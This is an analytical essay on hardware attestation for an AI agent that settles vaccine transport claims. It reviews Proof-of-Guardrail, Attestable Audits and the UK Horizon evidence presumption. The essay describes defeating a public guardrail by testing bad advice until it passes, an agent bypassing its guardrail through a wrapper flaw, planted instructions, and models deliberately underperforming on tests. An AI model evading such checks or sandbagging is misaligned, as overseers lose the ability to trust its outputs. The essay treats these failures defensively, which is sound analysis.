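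For the second possibility, the auditor can check the attestation report for the server's patch level at the time. This shows whether the server had AMD's August firmware, but the platform firmware wasn't due until December, so the auditor can't rule out Mior from the patch level alone. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which the cloud company had and the shipper did not. If the server was on the list of known machines and the cloud company had no stake in the claim, an attack is possible but unlikely.

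The auditor can then avoid most of the problem by repeating the decision using the recorder's signed readings, the warehouse's collection date and both companies' copies of the clause register, which all come from outside the server. If the result matches the payment, the payment was correct even if the attestation is now worthless as evidence.

A decision under clause 7.4, on whether the carrier took "all reasonable steps", is harder to repeat because a language model may have summarised the evidence, and running it again can give a different summary. Without a trustworthy attestation, nobody can show which model wrote the original summary or what instructions it had. The auditor should treat that summary as an unsigned document and go back to the driver's messages and call records.

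In the audit report, "the hardware no longer supports this record" is more accurate than "this record is false". The carrier can't recover €400,000 just because researchers broke a chip of the same type. But the attestation no longer settles the dispute, so the shipper should have to prove its claim from the other evidence.

To make this easier, both companies should re-enter the hashes of all their existing records in the outside log on the day of the announcement, including any that never got a receipt. This stops anyone who steals a key afterwards from passing off forged records as ones made before that day, but it can't correct records that were already false.

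## What a valid attestation says about correctness

An attestation supports a conclusion about a computation, but whether the vaccine payment was right also depends on facts that no chip can detect. Even if the hardware is sound, every signature is valid and the payment passes all eleven steps of the audit, the carrier may still have paid €400,000 that it did not owe, because none of those steps required anyone to look at the vaccines.

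### From "this code ran" to "this was right"

Jin and colleagues, who attested a chatbot's guardrail, write the conclusion as a formula. A public program *f* runs inside a TEE on an input *x* and sometimes a secret input *s*, and returns a result *r*. If the hardware holds, and the expected measurement really belongs to *f*, a valid attestation shows that

*r* = *f*(*x*, *s*)

for some *s* that the verifier may never see. In other words, this code produced this output from these inputs. For the vaccine payment to be right, five more things have to be true:

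1. The inputs describe the world. The temperature file has to show how warm the vaccines were, which may differ from what the probe measured.
2. The code does what its authors meant. A program that counts 8.0 °C as "above 8 °C" will run exactly as written and give the wrong total.
3. The rule fits the case. If the shipper loaded the vaccines warm, a rule that only counts minutes makes the carrier pay for the shipper's mistake.
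4. Any judgement by a language model is sound. The model may misread the driver's messages, or a planted instruction may mislead it.
5. The outside world carries out the decision. The bank has to pay the right amount once, to the right account.

If each of these five assumptions held in 99% of claims, independently of the others, all five would hold in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of claims. Even with perfect attestation, about one claim in twenty would depend on a false assumption. Some of those claims would still be correct by luck, for example if a badly placed probe read warm and the vaccines were warm too.

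*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies can support each other, uses the example of a self-driving car that should stop at stop signs. Someone writes a program to do this, and the program decides whether to stop based on camera images. A TEE can certify that the decision came from that program and those images. If a tree branch hides the sign and the program decides to keep driving, the certificate is still valid.

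### A probe beside the door

Suppose clause 1.4 of the transport contract requires the temperature probe to be among the boxes of vaccine, but the person loading the truck clips it beside the rear door. On 3 October warm air leaks past the door seal, and the probe reads 9 °C for 42 minutes. The vaccines, in the middle of the load, stay at 6 °C.

The recorder's chip signs 42 accurate readings of the air beside the door. The sequence numbers have no gaps, and the outside log issues its receipts. The warehouse confirms the collection date, so the gate selects version 3, counts 42 minutes and orders the payment. The shipper receives €400,000 even though the vaccines are still good. Six months later the auditor counts the readings again and also gets 42.

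More cryptography would not help, since nobody altered anything. The gate should also check a second measurement that is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, such as one from a separate logger packed inside a box. A second probe clipped beside the first would not work because it would give the same reading. The gate could refer the claim to a person whenever the two measurements differ by more than 2 °C for over ten minutes. Here the probe and the logger would differ by 3 °C for 42 minutes.

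The receiving warehouse should also photograph the probe before anyone unloads the truck. Measuring the boxes' temperature on arrival is less useful, because vaccines that did warm up on 3 October may have cooled again by then.

### A proof that a filter ran

Much can depend on the secret input *s*. In Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, it is the agent itself. To keep the agent's prompts private, the developer starts a public wrapper program, which includes the guardrail, in a Nitro enclave. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent. A proxy inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, and it applies the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. Users can compute the expected measurement from the published source code without seeing the agent.

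The researchers built this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and ran it as a bot on Telegram. In their sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token, and the bot advises against it and offers an attestation. This version of the bot leaves the question out of the attested data, so if the bot answered only "yes", someone could later pair that answer with a different question and the proof would still be valid.

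In the three tampering tests described earlier, the changes showed up as a wrong measurement, an invalid signature or a hash that did not match. Those results show that the researchers connected the parts correctly. The delays were modest:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter, Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer, in the content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
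| Fact-checker, Loki | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answer, in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%, which matches the two rows from the content test, but the average of all four rows is 30%. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The enclave's server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the very small machine it was compared with. That is about $138 a month instead of $7.50, a minor expense for a company that settles €400,000 claims.

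The filter's accuracy matters much more. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe material, so 46 of every 100 unsafe responses would pass with a valid proof. The published figures also imply that about 22% of the test material was unsafe. Of the material that the filter passed, 13% was unsafe. If real conversations resemble the test set, a user who receives a valid proof can conclude that the risk of an unsafe response has fallen from roughly 22% to 13%. The fact-checker missed 19% of the false claims and rejected 39% of the true ones.

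Errors like these are one reason the researchers refuse to call the system proof of safety. Another is that the guardrail has to be public so that users can check its measurement. A dishonest developer can therefore test the agent against a copy until its bad advice gets through, then present that advice with a genuine proof. The agent is also unmeasured code inside the enclave, and it could bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper lets it run commands there.

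Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text prompts, which can't execute anything, and asking developers to use guardrails that researchers have tested well. Even with these measures, the attestation in their own experiment covers the request for a verdict but not the model that gave it, because the enclave called Llama Guard through an outside service.

### Tying a test score to the running model

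A buyer may also want to know how well the model performs without a filter. Developers publish test scores, but an outsider normally can't tell whether the model behind a service is the one that earned them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect the two without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer:

1. If the model is too large, the developer loads it into a TEE, which makes a smaller copy by storing the weights less precisely. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
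2. The developer and the auditor send encrypted files to a fresh TEE, which runs the auditor's tests on the model. It signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score, and publishes this in a transparency log.
3. When the service runs, its TEE compares the loaded model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the score.

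The researchers tested a compressed version of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in a Nitro enclave, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. They compared it with the same compressed model on ordinary processors and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
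| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave took 48 times as long per token as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times emphasised in the paper compares an unprotected processor with the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave takes almost two minutes to produce a 200-token answer. It is slow mainly because it has no GPU, and the researchers expected a confidential GPU to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. That now looks pessimistic, since H100s lost only 4–17% of their throughput in the benchmarks described earlier.

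The scores need more caution than the costs. A toxicity rate of 2.4% on 500 prompts is about 12 answers, so the true rate for such prompts could easily be from 1% to 4%. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so each run gives a slightly different score. A developer could repeat the audit and show only the best result, unless the auditor requires the log to include every run.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a developer could offer the full model to users and treat the audit of the compressed copy as a valid approximation. Their results make me doubt this. The two versions scored 7.5 percentage points apart on general knowledge, although the GPU setup differed in other ways. The signed link shows where the compressed copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

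A good score may also be a poor predictor of how well the agent does its job. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can judge if a carrier took "all reasonable steps" to protect a load, as clause 7.4 requires. The agent's prompt and tools affect its behaviour too, and some models can deliberately do worse on tests. For the vaccine agent, the two companies should write their own test from old claims whose outcome both accept, and run the whole agent on it.

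The method is still useful for ruling out mistakes, such as attaching one model's results to another or deploying the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's operator who, after an accident, has to show in court that the model driving the car was the one that passed the audit.

### When the supplier keeps the code secret

The shipper and the carrier can both read the agent's program, but many software suppliers would refuse to let them. The carrier would then receive a valid attestation with a measurement that it can't connect to any source code. It could use that measurement only to confirm that today's program is the same as last month's.

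One remedy is to tie an audit to the hash. A reviewer whom both companies trust reads the code under a confidentiality agreement, builds it, and signs a statement that gives the measurement and describes what the review covered. The reviewer should also state plainly there what the review left out. The carrier can then accept that measurement without seeing the code, but it has to trust the reviewer's competence.

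Schnabl and colleagues' method is another option because it also works for systems other than language models. The supplier sends its encrypted program to a TEE, the carrier sends 1,000 test claims the supplier has never seen, and the TEE publishes the number of correct results along with the program's hash. If all 1,000 are correct, the carrier can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3% for claims like those in the test.

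That calculation doesn't cover deliberate tricks. Suppose the program adds 15 warm minutes whenever the load is worth exactly €400,000. It would pass every test that contained no such load, but a competent reader of the source code would probably notice the line. For a payment of this size, I would insist on the reviewer and treat the secret test as a useful extra.

Both kinds of audit apply to one exact build, so if a review takes three weeks, a security fix has to wait just as long. The companies can avoid much of this delay by dividing the software as Proof-of-Guardrail does. The supplier keeps its agent secret, while the short gate program that holds the payment key is public. The carrier then relies on the private agent to be useful without having to trust it with the money.

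### Repeating the computation or proving it

An auditor who distrusts the chip can repeat the decision from the original files, a method called re-execution. For the vaccine rule, this takes less than a second. Re-execution works for a language model only if the operator recorded the model's random choices, and even then a different processor may round numbers differently and change the result.

Blockchains use re-execution on a large scale. Allen and colleagues explain that many computers run the same program and have to agree on the result. This also keeps the service available when some of the computers fail, but it doesn't by itself keep the data secret.

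A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check the work without repeating it. Allen and colleagues say that people in the field often use "zero-knowledge" to mean only that a proof is short. The vaccine companies need just the short proof, since neither has anything to hide from the other. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for language models as orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

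With re-execution or proofs, the carrier no longer has to trust the chip maker, but the inputs are no more accurate. Given the readings from beside the door, both methods would confirm 42 minutes and a debt of €400,000.

The auditor would also miss a bug, because they would be running the same faulty program. A second program, written by another team from the text of clause 7.2, is more likely to expose it. The two teams could still misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, which is why the signed list of worked examples matters.

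### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

It was hard for the subpostmasters to challenge Horizon's records because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a 1984 law required anyone using a computer's record as evidence to show first that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repealing this rule in 1997, and the presumption that computers work properly replaced it in 2000. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the record must prove that the software was working.

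According to Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the threshold for raising such a doubt is low in principle. In practice, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records, and the subpostmasters had only a terminal and an unexplained shortfall. A speaker told the House of Lords that the Post Office disclosed no error logs for 18 years before 2019, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Each conviction then made the next one easier. A passage quoted in infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* explains that successful prosecutions seemed to confirm Horizon's reliability, although courts had convicted people "on the basis that the Horizon data must be correct".

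Other systems besides Horizon have caused such trouble. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June the Post Office was still opposing appeals over convictions that involved Capture, its earlier software. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, describes a bug in the court service's IT system that overwrote some evidence and made other evidence disappear.

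The presumption is still in force. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Under her amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after hearing from the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister would rather change the rules of criminal procedure. The bill became law on 8 May, according to UK Parliament.

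The main argument against a stricter rule is that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so proving that each system works could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence found in nearly every case should not be above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Arbuthnot pointed out that other countries manage with stricter rules. By the minister's own account, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

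A TEE could help a party meet half of the French requirement, because a valid attestation and an intact log are good evidence that nobody altered a record. They are much weaker evidence that the record is reliable, and a judge who hears that the hardware has "verified" a record could easily assume that it is.

The ministry's suggested scope for reform would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not what a device merely captures, such as a breathalyser reading. In the vaccine case, the gate's total of 42 minutes would get closer scrutiny even though it is right, while the probe's misleading reading of 9 °C arguably would not.

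The ministry was considering only criminal cases, and a claim over spoiled vaccines would be a civil one. But *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, notes that the presumption also matters in payment disputes, and Arbuthnot asked the minister whether the civil rules would change too. If English law governs the transport contract, the companies shouldn't wait for an answer. They can agree that a valid attestation proves which program ran and on what data, and that either side may still dispute the readings, the code and the rule without first showing a fault.

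### What it is worth to rule out tampering

Supporters of attestation can fairly reply that it makes disputes easier to settle by ruling out some possible causes. If the carrier knows that nobody changed the program, the clause or the readings, it can focus on the probe, the approved code and the meaning of the contract. A photograph of the probe beside the door might settle the vaccine claim in an afternoon.

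Ruling out one cause also makes every remaining cause more likely, including any that are wrong. Suppose an investigator of a Horizon shortfall initially assigns a probability of 40% to theft, 40% to a bug and 20% to secret changes by Fujitsu. A sound attestation that excluded the secret changes would raise theft and a bug to 50% each. A prosecutor could present this as a stronger case against the subpostmaster, even though the probability of a bug, which would make the subpostmaster innocent, rose by the same amount. Excluding one cause helps only if somebody investigates all the others.

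The hashes make that investigation much easier. A subpostmaster's expert could have asked for the exact program and the exact transactions behind a shortfall, checked both against the signed record, and run the program again to look for the bug. The Post Office could not have quietly supplied a corrected version, but it could still have refused to supply anything, as it did with the error logs. The vaccine contract should therefore say that a party that fails to produce the file behind a hash can't rely on the record that contains it.

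### Which measure can catch which error

A valid attestation can expose the first two errors in this table. Detecting the others requires a different source of evidence, and a person has to check for several of them.

| Error | In the vaccine case | Measure that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed program | Someone adds a line that favours the carrier | Attestation against an approved measurement |
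| Untested model in use | The service runs a different model from the one that passed the test | An audit bound to the model's hash |
| Altered or missing record | Someone deletes twelve warm readings | Signatures, sequence numbers and an outside log |
| Broken hardware | A thief signs false reports with a stolen chip key | A list of known machines; re-execution elsewhere |
| True reading of the wrong thing | The probe is beside the door | A logger inside a box; a photograph before unloading |
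| False document | The delivery note has the wrong collection date | The warehouse's own record |
| Bug in the approved code | The program counts 8.0 °C as above 8 °C | Code review, worked examples and a second program by another team |
| Hidden trick in private code | The program adds minutes for certain loads | A trusted reviewer who reads the source code |
| Rule that doesn't fit | The shipper loaded the vaccines warm | A lawyer's review of the rule; a person for unusual claims |
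| Poor judgement by a model | The model misreads the driver's messages | Tests on old claims; a person who reads the original messages |
| Weak filter | The guardrail passes 46 of 100 unsafe responses | A measured miss rate, and limits on what the agent can do |
| Wrong effect | The bank pays twice | The bank's confirmation, compared with the order |
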